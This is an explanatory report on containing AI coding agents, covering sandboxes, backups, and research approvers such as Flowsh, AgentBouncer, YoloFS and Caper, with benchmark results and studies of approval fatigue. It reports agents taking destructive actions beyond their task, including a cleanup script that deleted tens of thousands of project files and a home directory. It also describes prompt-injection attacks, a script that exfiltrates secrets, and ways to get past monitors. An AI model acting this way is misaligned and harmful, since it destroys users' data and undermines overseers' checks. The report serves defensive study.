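The script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The script also damaged the `.git` folder, which holds the local version history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy in a remote repository. The script had already finished by the time the agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something.

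An instruction to delete only the mirror would not have helped, because the agent apparently believed it was doing that. A rule that checks command text would have been unlikely to catch the problem either, because the dangerous part was inside a script. Even a person reading the script would have needed to know that the folder contained junctions to see the danger.

A file limit enforced by the operating system could have contained the damage, but only if someone had set it to allow changes only inside the mirror. Such a limit applies to a file's real location, so the deletions would have failed as soon as the script followed a link into a read-only project. A sandbox with ordinary settings might have made no difference. If the developer had started the session in the live project, the sandbox would have treated that folder as the working directory and let commands change everything in it.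 Claude Code also had no sandbox when run directly on Windows.

An up-to-date remote repository would have restored the committed code and its history, but not files that the project excludes from version control, which often include large datasets and local settings. A separate backup that the agent's account couldn't write to would have covered those too. In the OpenAI forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, several users describe Codex deleting files outside the project, and one says that a separate storage device and a synchronisation program saved the files. Synchronisation works as a backup only if it keeps old versions, because otherwise it copies the deletion.

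Both measures were worth having here, because the write limit would have made recovery unnecessary and the backup would have worked even if the developer had set the limit wrongly.

### When a sandbox blocks needed work

Sandboxes can interfere with work, and users who get tired of this turn them off. Zhong and colleagues classed 41 of their 290 reports as cases where the sandbox was poorly suited to the work. Some sandboxes blocked test suites, builds or access to graphics processors, while others left important files exposed inside the boundary. After a failure, the harness would offer to rerun the command without the sandbox, and repeated offers pushed users to disable it entirely. Similarly, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

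Supervisors should plan for the sandbox to block some legitimate work. When a developer reports that it has blocked the tests, someone should be able to allow access to the one missing folder or host that day, because people will switch the sandbox off if that is the only quick fix.

A fixed list can't describe every safe use. An agent can safely download a public paper or read a confidential design document. Doing both in one session may also be safe, but instructions planted in the paper could lead the agent to send the document outside the company. Zhong and colleagues address this with YoloFS, their filesystem that holds an agent's changes for review. Two other research systems base the limits on what the agent has done so far or on what its task requires.

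### Flowsh: tracking where data came from

Flowsh, the shell that Kim and colleagues built at Microsoft and the CISPA research centre in Germany, attaches labels to data. One label records whether the source is trusted. Another lists who may read the data. As a command runs, Flowsh watches which files it opens and which sites it contacts, then combines their labels:

- The result is trusted only if every input was trusted.
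- The permitted readers of the result are the people who may read every input. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one file, and Bob, Carla and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carla may read text based on both.

Flowsh stores the labels with the files, so they persist across sessions. It holds a command's file changes in a temporary layer until the command finishes, then applies them if the policy allows. It has to check network requests before they are sent, because they can't be undone. In the researchers' tests, a request needed approval unless everything the command had taken in was trusted or the destination was entitled to read all of it.

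Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh on 17 office tasks and the 89 command-line tasks in the Terminal-Bench benchmark, running each task three times. They compared it with a lax sandbox that allowed everything, a standard one based on Claude Code's profiles, and a strict one that made files read-only and let the shell reach only package repositories. Each pair below lists the office tasks first and Terminal-Bench second.

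| | Tasks completed with an approver | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed with no approver | Office-task attacks that succeeded with no approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% / 77.5% | 6.7 / 9.7 | 94.1% / 77.9% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% / 64.4% | 5.7 / 10.0 | 76.5% / 64.8% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% / 1.9% | 0 / 0 | 47.1% / 2.2% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 88.2% / 67.8% | 1.2 / 0.4 | 58.8% / 61.8% | 0% |

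Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals than the lax sandbox on office tasks and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench. A lax sandbox normally asks for nothing, so the researchers added a request for every action whose safety it couldn't guarantee. They were therefore comparing Flowsh with a very cautious form of manual approval, which few people would put up with. They also assumed an ideal approver, who refused every action influenced by an attack and allowed everything else. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether Flowsh's requests would help real people decide correctly.

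None of the 40 attacks succeeded, even though the researchers assumed the worst case, in which an attacker controls everything the model writes after reading the planted text. With no approver, Flowsh completed all 24 runs of office tasks whose data was entirely trusted or entirely public, but only 6 of the 27 runs that mixed untrusted and confidential data. These mixed tasks are the most dangerous, but they include a lot of ordinary office work, such as answering a stranger's email using internal documents.

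Flowsh would be less useful against an overeager agent. Under the policy used in the tests, a command whose inputs are all trusted may send confidential data anywhere. If an agent posted a company's own script to a public site because that seemed helpful, and no untrusted content was involved, Flowsh would allow it. A stricter policy could catch this but would require more approvals. Flowsh is also a Linux prototype. It made completed tasks 17–34% slower, and 21 Terminal-Bench runs failed because it ends all of a command's processes when the command finishes, including servers the task still needed.

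### AgentBouncer: deciding on each system call

A program must make a system call, a request to the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or use the network. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a system that pauses relevant calls and decides on each one before it takes effect.

Most system calls are routine, so AgentBouncer first checks a list of 60 kinds of access that it always allows, along with decisions it has already made during the task. A language model decides the rest. It receives the user's task, the agent's tool call and stated reason, and the system call, and judges whether the system call is safe and whether the task needs it. The model must deny unsafe calls, and it allows safe calls that are clearly necessary. When a call's purpose is less clear, the model must be more certain that the call is safe before allowing it.

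In one of the researchers' examples, an agent uses a tool described as a patch checker. The tool does check the patch, but it also deletes a system file of group passwords. Both the tool call and its output look harmless. A rival system that reacts to events after they happen detected the deletion and killed the program, but the file was already gone. AgentBouncer blocked only the deletion, and the agent finished its task.

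Joos and Pradel ran 340 attacks, combining 85 goals with four methods: planted instructions, malicious tools, malicious scripts on the machine and malicious code in the repository. Without supervision, 99.41% of the attacks succeeded. AgentBouncer reduced this to 10.59%. In runs without an attack, the agent solved 72.94% of its tasks with AgentBouncer and 71.47% without it, and AgentBouncer caused 0.25% of harmless tool calls to fail. It added 47 seconds and $0.0036 per task.

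Those are good results for a system that interferes so little, but 36 attacks still got through. The operating system enforces each decision reliably, but a model makes the decision, and it can be wrong. It also reads a task description that an attacker may have influenced. AgentBouncer therefore belongs inside fixed limits. It can reduce the damage an agent does with the access it needs, but it is a weak reason to leave a production password on the machine. The tests concerned attacks, so they give little indication of how the model would judge an agent that goes too far while trying to complete its task.

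### A policy for a repository agent

Suppose a company wants an agent to fix bugs in its online shop. The agent has to edit files, run tests, install packages and propose changes. A reasonable policy, using existing tools, could read as follows.

- **Files:** The agent works in a container on a fresh copy of the repository. It can write to that copy and to a temporary folder. The developer's home folder is not in the container.
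- **Network:** The agent can reach the company's package registry and a proxy for the code host. A developer can ask the team's security lead to add another host.
- **Credentials:** The agent has its own account on the code host. The proxy holds the credential, which expires after an hour, and accepts pushes only to branches reserved for the agent. The tests use a database of invented customers, with a password that works nowhere else.
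- **Processes:** Everything the agent starts ends with the session, and nothing in the container can control programs outside it.
- **Configuration:** The harness settings are outside the agent's writable folders. Files that other programs run automatically are read-only. If the sandbox fails to start, the agent doesn't run, and it cannot retry a blocked command outside.
- **Recovery:** The agent's account cannot delete branches or rewrite history on the code host. A different account makes a nightly backup.

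Under this policy, an agent that hits a login error can search for other access tokens, but the container holds none that work on live systems. If a cleanup script follows the wrong link, it destroys only a copy, which the developer can replace. If a planted instruction tells the agent to send the customer database to an outside address, the agent can't reach the database or the address.

Some tests will fail at first. If one of them contacts a payment company's test service, the security lead should allow that single host after checking that the test sends no real customer data. The exception should apply only to this repository, so that other projects do not accumulate exceptions they do not need.

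The policy still allows the agent to weaken the shop's login check, add a vulnerable package, or put the source code in the wrong place on its own branch. A person has to catch those problems before merging. The company must also check what its build system does automatically after a push. Many build systems run the tests on every new branch, sometimes with production credentials available. If this one does, code the agent wrote inside the container will run outside it, with access to everything the policy was meant to withhold. The agent's branches therefore need a build environment without those credentials.

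## Inspecting a command before it runs

Even in a sandbox, the online shop's agent can destroy uncommitted work in its own copy. If a team lets an agent push to a shared branch, the agent can misuse that access by mistake. Before such a command runs, someone has to decide whether to allow it.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the decision to two points: what effects the command will have in the current workspace, and whether those effects fall within the user's request. A reviewer can break these into six questions.

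1. What does the command run? Include every script, build file and package it starts.
2. Which target does it resolve to? Replace variables, wildcards, links and default settings with the actual folder, branch, database or server.
3. Whose data is there? It may belong to a colleague, another team or a customer.
4. What leaves the machine? Look for uploads and pushes, and for web requests that carry data.
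5. Can anyone undo it? Find the backup or earlier version, and check that the command can't reach that too.
6. Did the user ask for it? Compare the effects with the user's own words, not with the agent's explanation.

A reviewer who can't answer the first question can only guess at the other five. Nobody will ask all six about each of several hundred tool calls, so the questions are best kept for commands that the sandbox doesn't fully contain or that run code nobody on the team has read.

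### Four commands

The agent in the auth.ts example asks to run `npm test`. The reviewer should read the "test" entry in the project's `package.json` file, which defines what the command runs, and check whether the agent has changed it. The main risk is to the database. Many test suites empty their tables between tests, which is harmless on a test database but would erase live data if the developer's shell still holds the live database's address. If the address is for a test database and the tests contact no outside service, the damage can't extend much beyond the project's files. The user asked for passing tests, so running them is part of the request.

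The command `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*` deletes the contents of a folder without asking for confirmation, and its text doesn't show which folder. If the variable `BUILD_DIR` is empty, the shell expands the target to `/*`, meaning every top-level folder on the computer. The reviewer can print the expanded path in the agent's own shell session and list what is there. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named `~` but deleted the user's home directory instead, because an unquoted `~` stands for that directory.

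Claude Code's rewind function would not bring the files back. It covers edits the agent makes with its file tools, but Anthropic warns that it doesn't track files changed by shell commands. Moving the folder aside gives the user the same clean build and lets them restore the files later.

The third command, `git push --force`, doesn't specify a repository or branch, so both depend on the machine's settings. Git normally refuses a push that would discard commits from the remote branch, but `--force` turns this check off. By default the command affects only the branch with the same name as the current one, but under other settings it can overwrite several branches. If a colleague has pushed work since the agent last looked, the command can remove that work from the branch.

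A request to fix a bug doesn't give an agent permission to rewrite shared history with a forced push. Before approving one, the reviewer should ask for a command that names the repository and branch, then run it with `--dry-run`, which does everything except send the updates. The output marks a forced update with a plus sign and gives the old commit, which someone may need to restore the branch. The `--force-with-lease` option is safer because it overwrites the branch only if it still points at an expected commit. The reviewer should state that commit explicitly. Otherwise Git relies on the machine's own record of the remote branch, which an editor can update in the background, and the push could then overwrite work that nobody has looked at. For branches that nobody should ever rewrite, the server can refuse forced pushes regardless of the options the agent uses.

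The mildest-looking command is `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`. In a test project that Wu and colleagues describe, this script reads `.env`, a file that often holds passwords, and tries to send its contents to an outside address. Neither the user's request nor the command gives any sign of this. From the command alone, a reviewer can answer only part of the first question (it runs a script) and none of the next four.

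### Why the text is not enough

A user asks an agent to remove the build artefacts and recompile, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. The `make` program follows instructions in a project file called a Makefile, and `&&` runs the second command only if the first succeeds. Wu and colleagues describe two workspaces that differ only in their Makefiles. In one, the `clean` instruction deletes `build/`, which the next command recreates. In the other, it deletes `src/` and `.git/`, which hold the source code and the local version history.

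An approver that sees only the request and the command has the same information in both cases, so it can only allow both or block both. A stricter approver would block harmless builds as well.

Text checks can still be useful. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more careful ones, an automated approver that allows or blocks commands in place of a person. The approver first unwraps commands hidden inside other commands or simple encodings, and follows links to find the real path. It then scores the command's structure, the type of action, the sensitivity of the paths and any match with known dangerous patterns. It allows the command if the weighted total is low and blocks it if the total is high. A language model can settle the cases in between.

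CARE also distinguishes commands that read files from commands that change them. It can allow a command that displays `/etc/os-release`, which identifies the operating system, and flag one that adds a line to `/etc/profile`, which many shells run at login. In the main test, it wrongly blocked 0.91% of harmless commands and took about two milliseconds per command, which is fast enough to check every command.

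However, CARE doesn't read the Makefile, the user's request or the conversation. Liu and colleagues present it as an addition to a sandbox, not a replacement for one. Rules that match text can also easily miss a command written in a different way. A rule that looks for `--force` will not catch `git push origin +main`, although the plus sign has the same effect. Liu and colleagues cite a past flaw in Claude Code that let attackers disguise a command as read-only by rewriting its spaces and shortening its options.

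Knowing exactly what a command does may not be enough to decide whether to approve it. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SABER* that resetting a database can be routine in development and catastrophic in production. The approver therefore also has to know which database the command would reset.

### Reading, dry runs, diffs and snapshots

Reading a script is the easiest way to learn what it does. This works if the script is short and everything it calls is readable too. A Makefile may call a script that calls another script, and a compiled program is unreadable without special tools. The agent may also be able to edit the file after the reviewer has read it, so the approval should apply only to the contents the reviewer saw.

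A dry run lists what a tool plans to do without doing it. Running `make -n clean` on the dangerous Makefile would normally print the line that deletes `src/`. If a Makefile calls a script, the dry run prints only the call, not what the script would do. Some lines also run even in this mode, including any that begin with a plus sign or contain `$(MAKE)`, according to the GNU make manual. A malicious Makefile could use such a line to cause harm during the inspection, so a dry run of an unfamiliar project should happen inside the sandbox.

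A diff shows which lines changed between two versions of a file. It shows a command's actual changes rather than the intended ones, but only after the command has run, so the reviewer needs a disposable copy of the files or a way to undo the changes. Git's diffs omit files that the project excludes from version control, and they can't show what data a command read or sent.

A snapshot saves the state before the command runs so that it can be restored afterward. Git alone is an incomplete snapshot for the same reason that its diffs are incomplete, and a command that deletes `.git` destroys the saved versions along with the files.

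### Staging changes with YoloFS

Staging keeps an agent's changes apart from the real files until someone accepts them. In YoloFS, a Linux filesystem by Zhong and colleagues, the agent sees what looks like the ordinary filesystem, but its changes go into a separate store. YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent a summary of the files that changed. If the result looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. When the agent finishes, the user reviews the net changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them; the agent can't commit them itself.

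Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS handles reads differently. When a command tries to open a file that no rule covers, such as a login key in the user's home folder, YoloFS pauses the command and asks the user about that file. The user can answer once or store a rule for the path, which then applies to any command that tries to open it.

Zhong and colleagues tested Claude Code with YoloFS on 11 small projects whose tools had hidden destructive side effects. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it assumed the damage was part of the task. One deployment script copied the source folder to its destination and then deleted the original. The agent noted the deletion but considered it normal. The user could still have rejected the change at the final review, but the researchers didn't test whether a real user would spot it.

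On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS needed an average of 0.4 user decisions per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone. Both completed nearly all of the tasks.

### Caper: run the command, then decide

In YoloFS, the agent that proposed the command is also the first to judge it. Caper, which Wu and colleagues published in October 2026, uses a separate model for that first judgement. Caper works in five steps.

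1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container in which the agent is working.
2. It runs the command once in that container, with the network off, and withholds the output from the agent. A tracing program records which programs start, which files they use and which connections they attempt.
3. It reduces the trace to a short effects report. This lists lasting changes to files (with the changed lines, if the file is small), attempted connections, output, and any reading of credential files. If a process tries to send something, the effects report also lists the files that the process had read beforehand.
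4. A language model receives the user's task, the conversation, the command and the effects report, and decides whether to allow the command. Its instructions are to treat all of this as evidence and never as orders, and not to assume that a command is safe because the trace shows no network or credential use.
5. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changes and passes on the output, so the command never has to run a second time. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

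Summarizing the raw trace in an effects report makes inspection practical. For a typical command, the trace was 62.5 kilobytes and the report was 0.9 kilobytes. The report for `check-deps.py` showed that the script had read `.env` and then tried to reach outside addresses, and the model blocked it because this went beyond a dependency check.

Telling the agent why a command was blocked lets it look for another way to do the task. In one task, the user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, which also dropped three tables. In a trial run, the database shrank from 32 to 20 kilobytes with no backup, so Caper's model blocked the command. The agent then read the migration script, copied the database and ran only the migration part. Claude Code's auto mode, which judges commands without running them first, allowed `make migrate`, and the three tables were deleted.

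The approver took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide, and the snapshot and tracing added roughly half a second to an allowed command. The agent and approver together cost about 1.9 cents per task, compared with 0.6 cents for the agent without approval.

### Results on SABER and YoloFS-Ext

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two benchmarks. One of them, SABER, by Hu and colleagues, gives an agent a legitimate request in a project that contains a hazard. In some tasks, an attacker has planted instructions in the project's files. Others have no attacker but offer a risky shortcut, such as resetting a whole database when a small change would do. In a third group, something in the project, such as a note in the README, shows that carrying out the request directly would be unsafe.

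Hu and colleagues tested 13 models and excluded runs in which the agent was simply incapable. Of the remaining runs, 70.1% of those with planted instructions ended in harm, as did 68.3% of those with no attacker. The harm rate was highest, at 82.5%, when agents had to notice a warning. A reviewer who looks only for signs of an attack will therefore miss much of the harm.

SABER has 716 tasks, of which Wu and colleagues used the 682 that need only a shell. They also corrected some scoring errors of the kind that inspecting text can cause. The original rules counted a search for the word "scp" as running the file-transfer program of that name, and counted writing a script as running it. The change warrants some suspicion because their own system, Caper, had the lowest harm under the corrected scoring, but it also had the lowest harm under the original rules, at 9.0% compared with 16.0% for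 auto mode.

The researchers built the second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, from 13 small projects in the YoloFS work. It has 102 dangerous tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool, for example to deploy the project, and the tool also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. The harmful code is in a plain script, behind a Makefile, at the end of a chain of scripts or in a compiled program. Each task has a harmless twin with the same request and command, and only the tool's code differs. The twins show whether an approver prevents harm by refusing everything.

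The comparison included five systems that judge text: CARE, auto mode and three models trained to classify unsafe content or actions (TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard).

| Approver | SABER: tasks harmed | SABER: completed safely | YoloFS-Ext: dangerous tasks harmed | YoloFS-Ext: dangerous tasks completed safely | YoloFS-Ext: twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
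| CARE | 15.0% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 15.7% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 44.7% | 94.1% | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 18.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 52.1% | 67.6% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS, agent's review only | 21.2% | 54.1% | 35.3% | 22.5% | – |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
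| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

On SABER, harm occurred in 14.8–18.8% of tasks with the approvers that judge text, not far below the 19.7% with no approver. With Caper, the rate was 6.7%. Each system ran each task only once, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between Caper and auto mode (95% intervals of 5.0–9.1% and 12.2–18.0%).

Comparing the dangerous tasks with their harmless twins shows why judging text fell short. Auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and the matching harmless command in 3.9% of the twins, so it did not distinguish between the two. Caper blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and the harmless command in one of the 102 twins. TS-Guard did worse than no approver, possibly because it stopped the agent from looking at the tools before running them. It blocked 38.9% of all commands but few of the harmful ones.

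To make the comparison fair, Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the approver instead of Anthropic's models, so these figures don't describe auto mode as most customers use it. In the cleanest comparison, they replaced auto mode's approver with Caper inside Claude Code and kept both models. This cut harm from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER. On YoloFS-Ext, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

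Caper reduced harm, but the agent also safely completed fewer of the SABER tasks (48.6%, compared with 57.4% without approval) and more often declined or stopped to ask. Caper blocked at least one command in 78.8% of the tasks. Every SABER task contains a hazard, so ordinary work should bring fewer interruptions, but nobody has measured how many. The 1.0% figure for twins counts only the command that runs the tool, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary work would be interrupted.

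In tasks where the danger was file destruction, harm occurred in 8.5% of tasks with CARE and 10.6% with Caper. The difference is too small to mean much, but a deletion is often visible in the command itself, so it makes sense to run a two-millisecond check first.

### Predicting effects and observing them

Running every command in a traced container requires a complex setup. Wu and colleagues tested a possible alternative on YoloFS-Ext, in which a model predicts a command's effects without running it. The model read the command and the files it referred to, up to three levels deep, and the approver judged its prediction instead of Caper's effects report.

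| What the approver had besides the conversation and command | Dangerous tasks harmed | Twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Observed effects without the changed lines | 13.7% | 2.9% |

Predictions prevented at least as much harm as observation. But the approver still blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, including every one that used a compiled program, which the predicting model couldn't read. The approver refused because it was still uncertain. A team could accept that for a few very dangerous commands, but in everyday work it would block most of the tools that the benchmark's users had asked the agent to run.

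When the effects report left out the changed lines, harmful outcomes in tasks involving overwritten files rose from 3 to 10, because a file's new size alone doesn't show that a comment has replaced the code. Human reviewers need the changed lines for the same reason.

Good evidence doesn't make up for a weak approver. Showing a weaker model the observed effects cut the share of harmless twins it blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The model had mostly stopped refusing harmless tools without getting better at recognising harmful ones.

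### Showing the changes to the agent afterwards

In the YoloFS comparison, the agent saw much the same file changes as Caper's approver, but only after the command had run, and it had to decide for itself whether to reverse them. On YoloFS-Ext, 35.3% of dangerous tasks ended in harm, which is half the rate without any approval but more than four times Caper's. The agent went back to an earlier snapshot in 66 of the 102 tasks, and only 3 of those ended in harm. In the other 36 it saw no need to go back, and 33 of those ended in harm.

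On SABER, YoloFS left slightly more harm than running commands without approval, although the difference could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues point out that a credential can't be recalled once the agent has sent it.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to YoloFS. Wu and colleagues reproduced the summaries and the commands for returning to an earlier state, but their version did not block any accesses, and they scored the files before any user had reviewed them. The full design would have prompted the user about some of the secret files, and the user could have rejected the final changes. Still, the result shows that the agent's own review is a poor substitute for a separate approver, even when the agent has the right information.

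### What a trial run misses

Caper observes only one execution, and a program can behave differently at another time or on another machine. Malicious software can detect that it is in a sandbox and wait. The agent can also install something that does no harm until the next build. Caper's approver has instructions to look for such delayed effects, but it can only judge what the trace and the changed files show.

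Neither benchmark includes an attacker who knows how Caper works. Such an attacker could split a harmful change into several commands that each look harmless, or plant text in a file that would appear in the effects report and mislead the model. The low harm rates therefore apply only to mistakes and to attacks that weren't designed to get past Caper.

Caper is also limited to shell commands. If the agent uses its file tool to overwrite a configuration file, the harness has to evaluate that edit from the tool call.

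The hardest limit is that restoring a snapshot can't undo effects outside the container, such as a sent email, a changed remote database or a job started on another machine, so the network has to stay off during the trial. Wu and colleagues suggest that a team could instead send the traffic to a proxy that records each request and returns a dummy answer. Access to a package registry is less of a problem, because whatever the agent downloads ends up in the container and is deleted with it.

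Testing a forced push without network access would record little more than an attempted connection. It wouldn't show whose commits the push would remove, so the reviewer still needs the dry run, the named branch and the expected commit. Migrating a live database calls for a rehearsal on a recent copy, a tested backup that the agent's account can't delete, and approval from someone who knows what the data is for.

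## What people catch when asked to approve commands

The six questions for inspecting a command are useful only if the person at the approval prompt asks them. A busy agent can request approval dozens of times in an afternoon, almost always for something harmless, and people pay less attention as the requests continue. Security researchers call this approval fatigue. In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic measured how much people miss, and several studies of developers help explain the result.

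### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real, harmless one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, because the study changed only the text on the screen.

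Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, so the miss rate, the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer lets through, was 86.4%. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue within a session explains only a small part of the overall result, because about five in six testers missed the command even early on. Shorter sessions or regular breaks would therefore not prevent most of the misses. The testers may have brought the habit of clicking "yes" from other software, or may never have thought of the prompts as part of the job.

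### Would developers do better on their own projects?

People might catch more in their own work than the testers did, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose. Someone working in a disposable environment can reasonably approve a deletion that they would refuse on their own laptop, and a person paid to finish a coding task has little reason to stop and read each command. A developer whose shell holds the password to a live database has much more reason to read them.

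Other parts of the design probably helped the testers do better than developers would at work. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The command was also clearly dangerous. Many harmful commands look safe, such as `make clean` in a project whose Makefile deletes the source code, and a person who reads only the prompt can't catch them.

The decline over a session is less certain than the overall figure. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in the early and late groups, or whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were mostly people who click through quickly, they might have missed the command at the start too. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. That makes it harder to compare people with auto mode, since a reviewer who refused every command would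 catch all the harmful ones.

Anthropic sells auto mode, the alternative to these prompts, and published these results in the announcement that made it the default. An outside vendor recorded the decisions, which reduces the risk of miscounting but not the risk that the experiment's design favoured the product. An independent team should repeat the experiment with developers working on their own code. Still, even a large error in the result would not make the ordinary prompt look like a reliable safeguard. If developers were four times as likely as the testers to catch the command, almost half would still miss it.

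### What approval rates show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts in everyday use, and takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading. The figure is weak evidence for that. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands and a reviewer who never looks approves 100%. A team will therefore learn little from its own approval rate about whether its reviewers would notice a dangerous command, and Anthropic needed the planted command to find out whether users would.

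Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. A plan comes once, before the work begins, and describes the task in ordinary language, so users can compare it with what they wanted. The difference suggests that people read plans, but someone who rejects a plan may prefer another design. Anthropic's figure doesn't show how often users rejected a plan because it was dangerous.

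### How one approval becomes a standing permission

Most people who tire of approval prompts eventually save an allow rule, which is often much broader than the request that led to it.

Suppose an agent keeps asking to run small Python scripts that check a data file. After the tenth request, the user saves the rule `Bash(python:*)`, which allows any shell command that starts with `python`. The user meant to approve only scripts like these, but Python runs whatever code it receives, so the agent can now use it to delete a folder, read a login key or contact a server without asking.

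By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules allowing interpreters such as Python, which it considers practically equivalent. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with allow rules. Even if they are shares of those with rules, about a quarter of active users had given the agent nearly unlimited shell access.

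Sixty-two percent of users had clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that bypasses permission checks, and 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode. These figures are from before auto mode became the default. Auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run, but they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

The same habits appear in reports of damage. Of the 290 reports of agents misusing files that Zhong and colleagues collected, 105 involved some failure of user review. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, in some cases because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, there was a prompt, but it showed the command and not what the command would do to the files. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

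Wang, Li and Tian (2026) point out in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* that "always allow" options and session-wide approvals reduce fatigue by silently widening what the user trusts. These options are reasonable to offer, since nobody should have to approve `npm test` forty times, but the user chooses how broad the rule is at the moment when they most want the prompts to stop.

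### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers to test whether those who check an agent's code closely also check its commands closely (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, November 2026). They asked how often respondents approved seven types of action without close review, including running destructive commands, changing production settings and reading secrets. (The first author is not the Wu who led the work on Caper.)

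Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance. Developers were most careful about letting the agent read secrets, but 21% still often approved this without close review, and 36% did so for access to the internet or connected tools.

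A reviewer can read code after the agent has finished, as a list of changed lines (a diff), and come back to it later. To answer an approval prompt, the reviewer has to interrupt other work and predict what a command will do. In the survey, developers who inspected diffs were also more careful about four types of action, including destructive commands, which fits this explanation. The survey can't show whether inspecting diffs made them more careful or whether they inspected diffs because they were already careful.

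Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear about more incidents and approve more commands. Developers working on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also reported less careful approval for six of the seven types of action.

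*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a smaller study by Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, found a similar gap between knowledge and behaviour. They interviewed 15 software engineers, then watched them code with an AI assistant. None included a security requirement in their first prompt, even those who had just discussed the relevant weakness. Training that lists past accidents may therefore change what people say about risks more than which commands they approve.

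The 61% measures self-reported habit and shouldn't be read as a miss rate. Approving a familiar, low-risk command without close review is often sensible. The survey also didn't ask about allow rules, so some respondents may have stopped seeing prompts for the types of command they considered safe.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. The share who said they had become less careful over time was also 33.6%, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time.

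Some developers may skip approval prompts because they prefer to watch the agent and interrupt it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 57% of respondents said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed.

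*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is less reassuring. It draws on interviews in mid-2025 with 17 developers, 12 of them at one large technology company, and identifies four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing the result. Developers rarely monitored agents live. When they looked at an agent's log, they mostly glanced at it, and they noticed trouble from signs such as an unusually long run. They also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made watching seem unnecessary. Monitoring is a poor replacement for approval when harm happens quickly, as with the script that damaged a live project on Windows, which finished in under two minutes.

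### When users write the rules in advance

People who decide badly under pressure might decide better beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages.

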